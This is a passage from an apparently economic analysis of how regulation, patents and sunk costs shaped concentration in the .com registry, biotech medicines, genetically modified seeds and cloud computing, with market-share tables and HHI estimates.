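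The current contract, ICANN's *COM Registry Agreement*, runs until November 30, 2030, and must then be renewed unless an arbitrator or court finds that Verisign has seriously breached it and Verisign ignores the ruling. ICANN can end the contract early only on similar grounds or if Verisign goes bankrupt. A rival's offer to run .com for half the price would not be grounds for replacing Verisign. In 2008, the US Justice Department recommended competitive bidding for renewals, according to *IP Interests Want to SOPA-Size .Com* by the Internet Commerce Association, which represents domain investors.

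ICANN's *Renewal of .COM Registry Agreement 2024* (2024) defends default renewal as a way to protect stability and encourage long-term investment. Its strongest evidence is that .com has run for more than 27 years without interruption. The risk of a failed transfer is also much greater for .com than it was for .org, because so many businesses depend on .com. But the contract already requires Verisign to deposit a copy of the registry's data with an independent agent every day, help with any transfer to a new operator and bear its own investment losses. A tender could also make reliability a condition of entry and give Verisign credit for its record.

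ICANN also maintains that it is not a price regulator. The price cap in its contract with Verisign copies the one in Verisign's separate agreement with the Commerce Department, the successor to the 1993 contract. But NTIA, the department's telecommunications agency, wrote in *The .com Cooperative Agreement* (2024) that it had no authority to set prices either. NTIA wanted a lower price, but any change needed Verisign's consent, and months of talks failed.

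The government's only real threat was to let its agreement lapse, which required 120 days' notice. On August 2, 2024, exactly 120 days before the term ended, the NTIA told Verisign that it intended to renew, as Bloomberg Law's *Biden to Renew .Com Contract With Verisign Amid Pricing Scrutiny* (2024) reported. The threat was weak because the agreement also limits Verisign's prices and bars it from selling .com names directly to the public. The NTIA noted that prices could be higher without the agreement. The government's agreement also renews automatically for six years at a time, so its next chance to withdraw is in 2030.

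## Biotech medicines: many inventors, few sellers

In domain names, one registry supplies hundreds of competing registrars. The biotech medicine industry has roughly the opposite structure. Thousands of small firms do research, and a much smaller group of large companies sells most of the resulting drugs.

The industry grew out of recombinant DNA, a method of moving a gene from one organism into another. Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, developed it in the early 1970s. A bacterium given the human insulin gene, for example, makes human insulin. Boyer and the venture capitalist Robert Swanson founded Genentech in 1976 to turn the method into products. By January 1988 the United States had 403 companies dedicated to biotechnology, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *New Developments in Biotechnology* (1988), a study for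 Congress. HCPLive (2007), citing OECD statistics, put the number at 2,196.

Drug sales are often more concentrated within the market for a particular disease than across the whole industry. The ten largest drug companies account for between a third and a half of the world's prescription drug sales, but if each has 4%, together they add only 160 to the HHI. Patients need a drug for their particular disease, however, and many of these narrower markets have very few sellers. For example, Eli Lilly, Novo Nordisk and Sanofi make over 90% of the world's insulin by value.

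### Safety rules for the laboratory

The first rule came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funds most academic medical research in the United States. Some scientists feared that altered bacteria could escape and cause disease, so in June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments. The guidelines were mandatory for researchers with NIH funding but voluntary for companies.

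The early guidelines on genetic engineering helped start-ups at first. In 1978 Genentech and a Harvard group were both trying to make human insulin in bacteria. Genentech's partners built the gene from chemicals, which the guidelines barely restricted. The Harvard group used natural human DNA and had to travel to a high-security laboratory in England, where contamination ruined the experiment.

In January 1980 the NIH relaxed its laboratory requirements for some experiments with a bacterial strain that scientists used in about 80% of studies, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). The NIH could revise its guidelines without a new law, and it republished them in full three times between 1978 and mid-1982. Because the rules were easy to revise and voluntary for companies, they probably kept few firms out.

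### Patents on living things

In 1972 Ananda Chakrabarty, a researcher at General Electric, applied for a patent on a bacterium he had altered to digest oil. In June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled five to four in his favour in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, holding that an altered organism could qualify for a patent even though it was alive. The Patent Office approved the first Cohen-Boyer patent that December.

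Sturdy (2025), in *The commercial roots of the genomic commons*, explains why patents mattered so much to the new firms. University scientists knew how to alter organisms but rarely had the money to develop a drug. Patents made entry easier in this case because scientists could use them to raise money years before they had a product, or license the invention to a larger company.

Stanford, which managed the Cohen-Boyer patents for itself and the University of California, offered a licence to any company. Nearly every biotech firm needed the method, so an exclusive licence would have let one company decide who could enter the industry. A company paid $10,000 to sign and $10,000 a year, plus a royalty of 1% or less on sales of finished products. By the end of 1981, 73 companies had signed, and 468 eventually did. *Is Bayh-Dole Good for Developing Countries?* reports that the patents contributed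 to 2,442 products with $35 billion in sales and earned the universities $255 million, or about 0.7% of those sales. A court had forced AT&T to license its patents in 1956, but no law required Stanford to license so widely.

The same article argues that industry would have adopted the method without any patent, since companies rushed to use it even though none could get exclusive rights. It makes the same point about Columbia University's Axel patents, which covered a way of putting genes into animal cells. Thirty-four firms paid $790 million in royalties on those patents, an average of about $23 million each. On this view, patents on basic methods worked mainly as a tax on later inventors, though the Cohen-Boyer patents imposed a light one.

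Patents on research tools became a larger problem in the 1990s, when firms began to claim gene fragments of unknown function. By early 1994 Human Genome Sciences had applied for patents on 9,900 sequences, and Incyte said it had applied for 40,000 more. Sturdy finds that large drug companies worked to keep such fragments free of patents because they would have had to pay for access to them. The same companies benefited, however, when start-ups patented possible drugs.

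### University patents and the Bayh-Dole Act

The Bayh-Dole Act, passed in December 1980, let universities own patents on inventions from federally funded research and license them as they chose, including exclusively. *University Controlled or Owned Technology* (2024) reports 589 new university patents in 1985 and 3,721 in 2001, although the figures come from different sources.

The Act's supporters often point out that the government had licensed fewer than 5% of its 28,000 patents by 1980. A former head of Stanford's licensing office gives this figure in an article on the education website EdUp Experience (2024). But many of those patents came from defence contractors that had chosen not to keep the rights, so companies had already shown little interest in them.

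The Act also changed less for biotech than its date suggests. According to Sturdy, by the early 1970s the NIH already let universities with approved patent policies keep their patents and grant exclusive licences. Stanford applied for the Cohen-Boyer patents under that system, and the early biotech firms Genentech and Biogen were in business before 1980. The Act made an existing practice general and permanent, which may have reassured investors.

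### Why inventors rarely sell the drug

Genentech licensed its insulin to Eli Lilly, which already dominated the American insulin market. Lilly ran the trials, won approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1982, sold the product and paid Genentech a royalty. Vaccines followed the same pattern. Teams in Edinburgh, San Francisco and Paris had made good progress toward a genetically engineered hepatitis B vaccine by 1981, according to *Biotechnology and the transformation of vaccine innovation*, but for years two large companies, Merck and SmithKline, supplied the American market.

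Since 1962 American law has required companies to prove in controlled trials that a new drug works, not just that it is safe. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. In 2020 the health economist Olivier Wouters and two colleagues put the median cost of developing a new drug at $985 million, including the cost of failures and of tying up money for years. An earlier estimate, based on confidential data from larger companies, was $2.6 billion. The cost of a trial doesn't depend on who runs it or how many people later buy the drug, so it works like the sunk cost F in the first section's formula. The National Academies' *SBIR/STTR at the National Institutes of Health* (2015) reports that 45% of the small-business projects it surveyed needed FDA approval, and describes the expense and time as formidable for small companies.

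High costs explain why few firms sell drugs, but not why so many others survive by inventing them. *When Does Start-Up Innovation Spur the Gale of Creative Destruction?* (Gans, Hsu and Stern, 2000) offers an answer. A start-up with a working invention can compete with an established company or cooperate with it by licensing the invention, forming an alliance or selling the whole firm. Cooperating lets the companies avoid a price war and saves the start-up from building what its partner already has.

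Suppose a drug would earn an established company 100 if it faced no competition. If the start-up launched the drug itself, each company would earn 30, but the start-up would first have to spend 20 on a sales force and staff who know how to get drugs approved. It would keep 10 and the established company 30, or 40 in total. If they made a deal instead, they would have 100 to share. If they split the extra 60 equally, the start-up would get 40, four times what it could make alone. If it needed to spend more than 30, it could not profitably launch the drug, and a deal would be its only way to earn anything.

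The start-up has to reveal its invention to sell it, and the other company may copy it. If copying would leave the start-up with nothing, in this example it should negotiate only when the chance of copying is below 75%. Patents reduce that risk. Most people expect strong patents to help newcomers challenge incumbents. In this model, they also make it safer for newcomers to sell to incumbents.

Gans and his colleagues tested the model on 118 projects at small research firms, about half funded by venture capital and half by federal small-business grants. Firms with a patent on the project were 23 percentage points more likely to cooperate. Firms that had no patent and thought they could obtain the sales or manufacturing assets they needed cooperated less than 15% of the time, compared with over 55% for firms that had a patent and thought they could not obtain those assets. More than half of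 the biotech projects ended in cooperation, compared with just over 20% in industrial equipment. The effect of venture capital was weaker and disappeared in some versions of the test. The sample is small, and the firms rated their own assets. The sample also includes only products that reached the market, so it cannot show how many start-ups failed because they found no partner.

Biotechnology had contributed to more than 55% of new FDA-approved products by 1997, but none of that year's ten largest drug companies had started as a biotech firm. Seven of those ten had been among the top fifteen in 1973.

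Covid vaccines show how much a biotech firm's ability to sell its own product depends on who pays for the trials. BioNTech, a German firm, worked with Pfizer, which ran the main trial and sold the vaccine in most countries. Moderna had never sold a product, but it launched its vaccine under its own name after the US government put about $1 billion into development and ordered doses in advance.

### Drug approval and firm size

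The FDA's rules may have helped large companies in a second way, by weakening their smaller rivals. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) compared trends in research productivity at American drug companies with those in Britain, to separate the FDA's effect from changes in the science. It found that smaller American companies suffered devastating losses of research productivity. The largest companies lost only a little, and they apparently gained overall because reduced competition increased their sales. Britain also tightened its drug rules in the 1960s and early 1970s, so the comparison measures the effect of the stricter American system, not of regulation in general.

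Klepper's argument that larger firms gain more from research may apply to drugs too. Rebecca Henderson and Iain Cockburn found in 1996 that larger drug research efforts were more productive because they could spread fixed costs and share knowledge between projects, according to *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions on pharmaceutical innovation* (2025). But start-ups have supplied many of the new drugs, so size cannot matter this much in every kind of research. Its advantages seem to be greatest in trials and sales.

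The Cato Institute describes a debate in which critics of approval stress the cost of entry and supporters stress the reassurance it gives customers. The economist Parker Rogers tested both claims by comparing types of medical devices for which the FDA eased the rules with types for which it left them unchanged. More new firms entered the types with easier rules, and serious injuries did not rise measurably. For devices, at least, the cost of approval deterred more firms than the reassurance to customers attracted.

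### Small markets under the Orphan Drug Act

The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 gave companies a reason to develop drugs for rare diseases, later defined as those affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans. A company could claim a tax credit for half the cost of its trials, and once the FDA approved the drug, no one else could sell the same drug for that disease for seven years. The FDA approved about ten such products in the decade before the Act and has approved hundreds since.

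The Act's tax credit lowered one barrier by reducing the sunk cost, while its seven-year right raised another by limiting the number of sellers. Human growth hormone had only two sellers for several years, as mobile phone service did at first in each American city. Genentech won approval for its version of the hormone in 1985, and in 1987 the FDA approved Eli Lilly's, which differed by a single amino acid, one of the building blocks of a protein.

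But the Act also helped some start-ups become sellers. Growth hormone was the first drug that Genentech sold under its own name. Genzyme, founded in 1981, built its business on a treatment for Gaucher disease, a rare inherited disorder. The treatment's main trial had only twelve patients, and a few salespeople could visit most of the specialists who treated the disease. A small market with a small sunk cost can support an independent seller, though a larger company may later buy it, as Sanofi bought Genzyme in 2011 for about $20 billion.

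### Law, science or money?

A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the legal changes of 1980 caused the American biotech boom, as many people believe, because other events that year could also have encouraged it. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the number of new firms started each year peaked at nearly 70 in 1981, and that about 60% of the companies operating in 1988 had started between 1980 and 1984. In 1980 the NIH also relaxed its guidelines, and Genentech first sold shares to the public. Genentech's share price rose from $35 to $89 in twenty minutes, which must have encouraged other founders and investors as much as any court ruling.

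Comparing countries is a better test. *Commercial Biotechnology*, an earlier study for Congress, compared the United States with Japan and four European countries in the early 1980s.

| | Patents on altered microbes | Drug approval rules | Venture capital | Who developed biotech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Strict | Plentiful | Start-ups and established companies |
| Japan | Yes, with possible exceptions for hazardous ones | Strictest | Scarce | Established companies |
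| Switzerland | No | Loosest | Scarce | Established companies |
| Britain | Yes | Looser than in the US | Scarce | Established companies and a few start-ups |

Japan's laboratory guidelines were also the strictest of the six countries, and America's were the loosest. The legal explanation therefore fits Japan fairly well, as it does Switzerland, which did not allow a key kind of patent. It does not fit Britain, which had strong biology, patents almost as broad as the American ones and easier drug approval, but few start-ups. The clearest difference was money. The study ranked finance, public research funding and trained scientists as the most important of ten factors, and put safety rules and patents in the middle group. The ranking reflects the analysts' judgement, but the British case supports it. Eisner's *Report Cites Threats To U.S. Leadership In Biotechnology* reported that in 1991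 Congress's analysts again attributed the American lead to basic research and the ability to turn it into products.

But the supply of money depended partly on law. Congress cut the tax on capital gains in 1978, and in 1979 the Labor Department clarified that pension funds could invest some of their money in venture capital. These rules applied to every industry and also helped software and computer firms. Government also chose to fund research, spending $2.7 billion on biotechnology in 1987, more than all American companies spent on it. The objection is therefore right that science and venture capital made the difference rather than the patent decisions of 1980, but government policy supported both.

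Germany was late to regulate genetic engineering. The chemical company Hoechst applied in 1984 to make genetically engineered insulin near Frankfurt, but a court stopped the project in 1989 because no German law covered the technology. Parliament passed one in 1990, and the plant opened in 1998, sixteen years after the FDA approved Lilly's insulin. Germany had fewer than 100 biotech firms in the mid-1990s. Parliament eased the law in 1993, the government began to subsidize regional biotech clusters, and a stock market for young companies opened in 1997. By 2000 the country had more than 300 firms. Hoechst lost years of sales because of the legal uncertainty, which delayed the start-ups but did not prevent them.

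The American lead in the number of firms also shrank. The OECD counted 2,196 firms in the United States, 804 in Japan and 755 in France, which gave France more firms per person than the United States. The OECD warned that countries define biotech firms differently, so the exact ranking means little. But small research firms eventually became common in countries with quite different early rules, and the cost of trials continued to favour large sellers in each of them.

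## Genetically modified seeds: approval costs and a handful of firms

The methods that let bacteria make human insulin also let scientists add genes to crops. Monsanto, then an American chemical company, and its rivals used them mostly to create plants that survive a weedkiller or poison insects. American farmers began planting engineered soybeans, corn and cotton widely in 1996, and by 2020 engineered varieties covered about 55% of the country's harvested cropland. Thousands of small research firms still supply the drug industry, but chemical companies soon bought most of the small firms that engineered crops. In *Concentration and Competition in U.S. Agribusiness*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), MacDonald, Dong and Fuglie (2023) estimate that Bayer and Corteva supply the seed for 72% of American corn acres and 66% of soybean acres.

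### What a developer must do

In 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which told existing agencies to regulate engineered products under existing laws. The USDA issues permits for field trials and decides whether a new plant could harm other plants. It regulates herbicide-tolerant crops only during the experimental stage (Farm Foundation 2005). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) treats a plant that makes its own insecticide as a pesticide. The FDA reviews food safety through a consultation that is formally voluntary but that developers routinely complete.

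The European Union wrote special laws for engineered organisms instead. A developer must get each engineered plant authorized, which requires a safety assessment and a vote by member governments. The EU approved no new engineered crops between 1998 and 2004, and European farmers still grow only one, an insect-resistant corn from Monsanto. The German company BASF waited more than a decade for permission to grow a potato with altered starch. It gave up on the European market in 2012 and moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to the United States.

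To bring one new trait to market, a developer finds a useful gene, inserts it into many plant cells, and grows these into plants to find the one in which the gene works best. Breeders then cross that plant with high-yielding varieties. Field trials take several seasons, and laboratories test the crop for toxins, allergens and changes in nutrition. The developer applies for approval wherever farmers will grow the crop and usually wherever buyers will import the harvest, because grain from many farms is shipped together. The developer must keep those approvals up to date for as long as farmers use the trait.

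### The cost of one trait

The two most widely quoted estimates come from surveys for CropLife International, the trade association of the large seed and pesticide companies.

| | 2011 survey | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Phillips McDougall | AgbioInvestor |
| Companies that supplied the data | 6 | 4 |
| Cost per trait | $136 million | $115 million |
| Part due to regulation | about $35 million (26%) | about $43 million (38%) |
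| Time from discovery to launch | 13.1 years | 16.5 years |

The figures call for some caution because the companies that supplied them would like cheaper approval. ISAAA's *Getting a Biotech Crop to Market* (2011) lists the six companies in 2011 as BASF, Bayer, Dow, DuPont, Monsanto and Syngenta. The surveys also cover only traits approved for planting in two countries and for import by at least five, so they describe the largest projects. University economists led by Nicholas Kalaitzandonakes estimated in 2007, using a narrower definition, that regulatory compliance for a corn trait cost between $6 million and $15 million.

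The delay may now matter more than the fees and tests. The total cost fell by $21 million between the surveys, but AgroPages points out that developers lost another 40 months of sales because of the extra years.

The formula from the first section gives a rough estimate of how approval costs affect the number of firms. If regulation makes up 38% of a developer's sunk cost, abolishing it would multiply the number of firms by √(1/0.62), or about 1.27, so a market with room for four developers would have room for five. The true effect is probably larger because this estimate ignores the cost of delay, but approval costs of this size would not reduce an industry from hundreds of firms to four.

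Approval costs matter far more for small crops. To recover $43 million over ten years, ignoring interest, a developer needs about 5 cents an acre each year on 90 million acres of corn. On a vegetable grown on 100,000 acres, it needs $43 an acre each year. A vegetable developer might need fewer foreign approvals, but even a tenth of the cost would be hard to recover.

### How the chemical companies bought the seed companies

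Before 1970, universities and government breeders developed most American crop varieties, and farmers often replanted seed from their own harvest. Hybrid corn was the main exception. Its offspring yield less than the parent plants, so farmers buy new seed each year, which gave private breeders a steady business. The market was already fairly concentrated between 1972 and 1989, when the four largest companies sold an average of 58% of corn seed and 60% of cotton seed, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *The Seed Industry in U.S. Agriculture*.

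Companies with engineered traits needed good varieties to carry them, so they began to buy the seed companies that had those varieties. Monsanto bought Holden's, which supplied parent lines to many corn breeders, for about $1 billion in 1997, and DeKalb, a leading corn seed company, for more than $2 billion in 1998. DuPont paid $7.7 billion in 1999 for the 80% of Pioneer, the largest corn seed company, that it did not already own. A 2009 report for a farm campaign critical of the large seed companies estimated that at least 200 independent seed companies had disappeared in thirteen years.

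By 2015 six companies led the world market for seeds and farm chemicals, and five of them then agreed to mergers. Dow and DuPont combined in 2017 and later spun off their farm businesses as Corteva. State-owned ChemChina also bought Syngenta in 2017, and Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018. American and European authorities approved the deals on condition that the companies sell some assets. Bayer sold its soybean, canola, vegetable and American cotton seed businesses to BASF, which had previously sold few seeds.

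| Crop | Four largest, 2000 | Four largest, 2015 | Two largest, 2018–20 | HHI, 2000–03 | HHI, 2018–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 60% | 85% | 72% | 1,500 | 2,700 |
| Soybeans | 51% | 76% | 66% | 900 | 2,300 |
| Cotton | 95% | 91% | 66% | 5,100 | 2,600 |

The shares for 2000 and 2015 come from the USDA Economic Research Service's *Mergers and Competition in Seed and Agricultural Chemical Markets*, and the other figures from MacDonald and colleagues' data. The HHI values leave out the smallest companies, which would add little. For corn and soybeans, the USDA estimated the 2018–20 shares by adding up the merging companies' 2016–17 sales. All three seed markets are now highly concentrated under the US merger guidelines, but cotton is much less concentrated than before.

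Between 1990 and 2020, the price of seed for crops grown mainly from genetically modified seed rose by 463%, while the prices farmers received for their crops rose by 56%. Better seed explains much of the increase in seed prices. MacDonald and colleagues cite an estimate that engineered corn and soybean traits are worth over $5 billion a year, with farmers keeping 44% of that value. They consider the evidence mixed on whether concentration itself raised prices.

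### Which causes fit the evidence?

In *Regulation and the Structure of Biotechnology Industries* (2006), USDA economists Paul Heisey and David Schimmelpfennig start from the theory of sunk costs, under which higher regulatory costs could push small firms out. They conclude that other costs and revenues more likely explained the consolidation up to that point. They also warn that market structure may partly shape regulation, because companies lobby over it. Among the large agricultural biotechnology firms, those with higher sales or research spending tended to spend more on lobbying and campaign contributions. This correlation is loose and covers only a few companies, and larger firms would probably lobby more on any issue.

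In the 1990s, when Monsanto and DuPont made their largest purchases, the USDA usually cleared an engineered crop in about six months. By 2011, it usually took about three years. Slow approval therefore can't explain who bought the leading seed companies, although it may have discouraged later challengers.

In cotton, approval costs were a barrier to developing engineered traits but not to selling seed. Americot, a Texas seed company, went from none of the market in 2000–03 to 27% in 2018–20. It licensed its traits from larger companies, so it did not have to pay for their approval. Domain name registrars could also enter cheaply because another company ran the expensive part of the business. Trait development was much more concentrated than seed sales. By 2009 farmers used traits that Monsanto owned or licensed on 95% of soybean acres, 81% of corn acres and 79% of cotton acres.

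Patents gave trait owners this position. After the Chakrabarty ruling, the Patent Office confirmed in 1985 that patents could cover plants, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2001 that they could cover whole crop varieties. A farmer who buys patented seed cannot legally replant the harvest, and a rival breeder cannot use the variety without a licence. An older form of protection, created by a 1970 law, allowed both. Bayer, Corteva and Syngenta own 86% of the patents on varieties of crops that are mainly engineered, but 35% of those on varieties of other crops. Patent law is the same for both groups, so patents alone cannot explain the difference. The engineered crops also have the largest markets, which may explain some of it.

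Patents and approvals can reinforce each other. Monsanto's first patent on herbicide-tolerant soybeans expired in 2015, and the University of Arkansas released a generic variety that farmers could replant. But someone had to keep the trait's approvals current in importing countries, and Monsanto promised to do so only until 2021. By then the large companies had moved most farmers to newer, patented traits.

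Chemical companies became the buyers partly because herbicide and seed sales were linked. Monsanto sold both glyphosate (Roundup) and soybeans that could survive it, so each sale of seed helped to sell the chemical. Chemical companies also had farm sales networks and staff who had experience with the EPA. The link between seeds and herbicides was probably strongest in the 1990s. In October 2025 Corteva announced a plan to split its seed and chemical businesses into separate companies.

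The best evidence for a research race comes from field trials. Companies had to notify the USDA or obtain a permit for each trial, which left a public record of who was doing research. Anderson and Sheldon (2024), in *R&D Concentration in Soybean and Cotton Markets*, used these applications to estimate the lowest concentration that each market could sustain. They found that companies spent more on research when the market was larger, so growth did not make room for many more companies, as Sutton's theory predicts. The leading seed companies have consistently spent about 10% of their farm revenues on research, and their total research spending rose from under $2 billion in 1990 to over $7 billion in 2014.

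General merger activity probably explains more of the 2015–18 deals than of the earlier ones. Revenues fell after 2014, and merging is a common way to cut costs in a shrinking market. The regulatory share of development costs had risen since 2011, but all six companies were large enough to pay it.

The drug industry also had strong patents, costly approval and a research race, yet its small firms survived. One reason may be that drug markets are larger. American farmers spend about $14 billion a year on corn, soybean and cotton seed combined, while a single arthritis drug, Humira, had worldwide sales of about $21 billion in 2022. A drug start-up can also sell a molecule that works on its own, whereas a crop trait is worth little without a good variety to put it in.

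### Testing rules and pesticide companies

The clearest statistical evidence that testing costs reduce the number of firms comes from pesticides, the industry most large seed companies came from. After a 1972 law, the EPA gradually required more tests of how pesticides affect health and wildlife. Testing rose from about 17.5% of the industry's research spending in 1972 to 45.5% in 1989. Over the same period, the number of companies developing new pesticides fell from 33 to 19, and the number of small ones from 16 to 6.

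Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo (1994), in *Regulation and Firm Size, Foreign-Based Company Market Presence, Merger Choice*, related the number of companies each year to the share of research spending that went to testing, averaged over four years. They controlled for total research spending, the cost of pollution controls, the industry's stage of growth and the price of farmland, which reflects demand from farmers. Because the number of companies might itself affect costs, they used two-stage least squares, which first predicts the costs from other variables. Higher research and testing costs reduced the number of small companies more than the number of large ones.

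The result is plausible but rests on at most eighteen years of data, during which testing costs rose as firms left. Herbicide sales also levelled off in the 1980s, so Klepper's industry life cycle would predict many exits even without new rules. Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo found that the industry's stage of growth and farm demand also mattered. Even among the ten largest American producers in 1974, five no longer sold pesticides by 1989.

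The tests also had benefits. In *Innovation and Regulation in the Pesticide Industry*, Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo estimate that a 10% increase in regulatory costs cut the number of new, more toxic pesticides by about 5%. But their *Regulation, Innovation, and Market Structure in the U.S. Pesticide Industry* reports that the rules led companies to abandon minor crops.

The pesticide rules may therefore have influenced the seed industry indirectly. By the time engineered crops were ready for sale, the remaining chemical companies were large and had spent two decades learning how to get products approved by the EPA.

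### The crops and developers that disappeared

The National Academies' *Genetically Modified Pest-Protected Plants* (2000) warned that testing costs could create "orphan crops", whose markets were too small to repay the research, and predicted that these costs would keep out start-ups, smaller seed companies and public breeders. The warning was largely right about the result. Farmers still plant almost only conventional varieties of wheat, rice, barley, oats, peanuts and most vegetables. They grow engineered papaya, squash, potatoes and apples only on a small scale.

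Several crops failed after passing review, so approval costs are not the only reason the industry has so few firms. Monsanto stopped selling insect-resistant potatoes in 2001 after fast-food companies and processors turned against them. It dropped a herbicide-tolerant wheat in 2004, partly because foreign buyers said they would refuse it. Calgene, a Californian start-up, won approval for the first engineered food crop, a slow-softening tomato, in 1994. It lost money growing and shipping the tomatoes, and Monsanto had bought it by 1997.

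Small developers sometimes won approval. Public researchers at Cornell and the University of Hawaii brought a virus-resistant papaya to farmers in 1998. Okanagan Specialty Fruits, a Canadian company with a handful of staff, won American approval in 2015 for an apple that does not turn brown, about five years after applying. A larger biotechnology company then bought Okanagan for $41 million. Unlike corn or soybeans, neither crop needed approval in many importing countries before its first sale.

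### Lighter rules for gene-edited crops

Gene editing changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen place, often without adding a gene from another species. In 2015 Argentina began treating many edited plants like conventional ones. The USDA had been telling individual developers that their edited plants fell outside its rules, and in 2020 it wrote a general exemption. A federal court struck down that rule in December 2024, restoring the older regulations.

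These changes brought in new developers. Agustina Whelan, Patricia Gutti and Martin Lema reported in 2020 that small firms and public institutes had filed most requests for gene-edited organisms in Argentina, whereas multinationals had dominated engineered crops. Some of these researchers worked for the regulator, so they had a stake in its success, but the count is simple. In Japan, a start-up began selling a gene-edited tomato in 2021.

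Few of the newcomers have become significant seed sellers. Calyxt, a Minnesota company, sold oil from edited soybeans in 2019, ran short of money and merged with another small firm, Cibus, in 2023. Pairwise, a start-up that Monsanto had helped to fund, launched edited mustard greens in 2023 and then licensed them to Bayer. It is hard to tell how many edited crops farmers grow, and a report for the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment relied partly on contacts in Canada, the United States, Argentina and Japan for this information.

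Patents remain an obstacle for these firms. A company that edits plants with CRISPR, the most common method, usually needs a licence for the basic patents, and Corteva is one of the main licensors in agriculture. Lighter approval rules do not reduce the cost of that licence.

The EU eased its rules later. Its highest court ruled in 2018 that gene-edited plants fell under the existing law on genetically modified organisms. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) describes a new regulation, adopted on June 17, 2026, that creates two categories. Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will be treated like ordinary crops once officials verify that they qualify. Plants with more extensive changes stay under the old rules. The lighter category excludes plants that tolerate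 herbicides or make insecticides, the two kinds of trait on which Monsanto built its seed business.

The EU's new genomic plant law allows patents on edited plants, but not on traits that occur in nature. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026), it also includes safeguards against market concentration and protects farmers' right to save seed. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) still lists patents among the reform's unresolved problems. Small European breeders have traditionally been free to breed from each other's varieties, and a patented trait could end that freedom.

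The European Commission will not apply the new rules until July 17, 2028, so they cannot have brought in any new firms yet. After that date, approval will become much cheaper for many edited plants, but patents will remain available. If small breeders still stay out, patents and research costs will be more likely reasons than approval costs.

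## Cloud computing: almost no early rules, and rules after twenty years

Drug companies and seed developers need a regulator's approval before they can sell a new product, but cloud computing providers have never needed it. These providers run data centres full of servers, and customers pay for the processing power, storage and software they use instead of buying their own machines. Decades before such services existed, the computer scientist John McCarthy expected companies to sell computing as a public utility, much like telephone service (Hogg and Bulla, *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, 2026).

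Governments wrote hardly any rules for the cloud industry in its first decade, so it is the best test among these cases of whether an industry concentrates without early rules. The cloud industry concentrated around three companies that were already large in other businesses.

### From one seller to three

Amazon opened its storage service in March 2006 and began renting out servers that August, through a division called Amazon Web Services (AWS). Google entered in 2008, and Microsoft launched its service, Azure, in 2010. Telephone companies, computer makers and web hosts entered too, but many soon left. HP closed its public cloud in January 2016, Verizon a few months later, and Cisco in 2017. Rackspace, once one of Amazon's main rivals, turned to helping customers run their systems on AWS and Azure.

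| Share of the world market | Mid-2010s | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | about 30% | 28% |
| Microsoft Azure | about 10% | 21% |
| Google Cloud | about 5% | 14% |
| All others | about 55% | 37% |

Amazon has roughly kept its market share, while Microsoft and Google together gained about twenty percentage points, nearly all from smaller firms. The older figures are rough and come from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm. The recent ones are from Statista, as reported in Faisal's *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (2026).

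The three largest firms' shares give a worldwide HHI of just over 1,400, below the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. National markets can be more concentrated. In Britain, AWS and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of spending in 2024, according to Data Centre Review's *AWS, Microsoft to face competition probe* (2025). City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags 'harmful' cloud dominance* put their combined share at up to 70%, and Google had 5% to 10%. These figures imply an HHI between about 1,800 and 2,600. European providers had 29% of the European market in 2017, by Synergy's count, and 15% in 2024, according to Kirkwood's *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (2026).

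China is a useful comparison because it requires foreign cloud companies to work through local partners, which has kept the American firms small there. Alibaba has about a third of the Chinese market, Huawei just under a fifth and Tencent about a tenth, which gives an HHI of roughly 1,500. Different firms under very different rules ended up with a similar market structure, which is good evidence for the cost explanation. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese firms copied Amazon's business model and the government favours domestic suppliers.

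### Why the market has few large firms

A cloud provider doesn't have to be a giant firm to save money by sharing servers among customers. Suppose a company needs 10 servers on average, with a standard deviation of 5. To cover nearly all its busy days, it has to own about 20. If 100 such companies share a pool, and their busy days are unrelated, the pool needs about 1,100 servers, or 11 per company. With 10,000 companies, it needs about 101,000, or 10.1 per company. Most of the saving comes from the first hundred customers. Pooling therefore better explains why companies stopped buying servers than why three providers serve most of those companies.

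Large customers, however, also want data centres in many countries, usually several in each area so that their systems keep running if one fails. Only a company that can spend billions of dollars before the revenue arrives can offer this. A small provider can still make money from a few data centres, as several European firms do, but it cannot easily compete for a multinational bank's business. The leaders also raise their spending as the market grows, which Sutton's theory predicts.

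AWS sells more than 200 services, including databases, security tools and software for training AI models. Writing a database service costs the same whether a thousand or a million customers use it, so the largest providers can afford the widest range. Klepper made the same argument about research in the car industry. Customers save effort by buying services that already work together.

Four other forces make it hard for customers to leave.

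- **Fees for moving data out.** Providers usually let customers bring data in for free but charge them to take it out, which the industry calls an egress fee. At AWS's standard American prices, moving 100 terabytes out costs about $7,800, more than three months of storage for the same data.
- **Proprietary features.** A customer who rents a plain server can run the same software on another provider's server. A customer who builds an application around Amazon's own database, DynamoDB, has to rewrite part of it to leave. Each provider also has its own system for deciding which employees and programs can use what, and a customer who moves must rebuild those permissions.
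- **Committed-spend discounts.** A customer can get lower prices by promising to spend a certain amount over several years. If it has promised $10 million a year and moves $2 million of work elsewhere, it still owes the first provider $10 million. A rival would have to do that work for free to match the deal.
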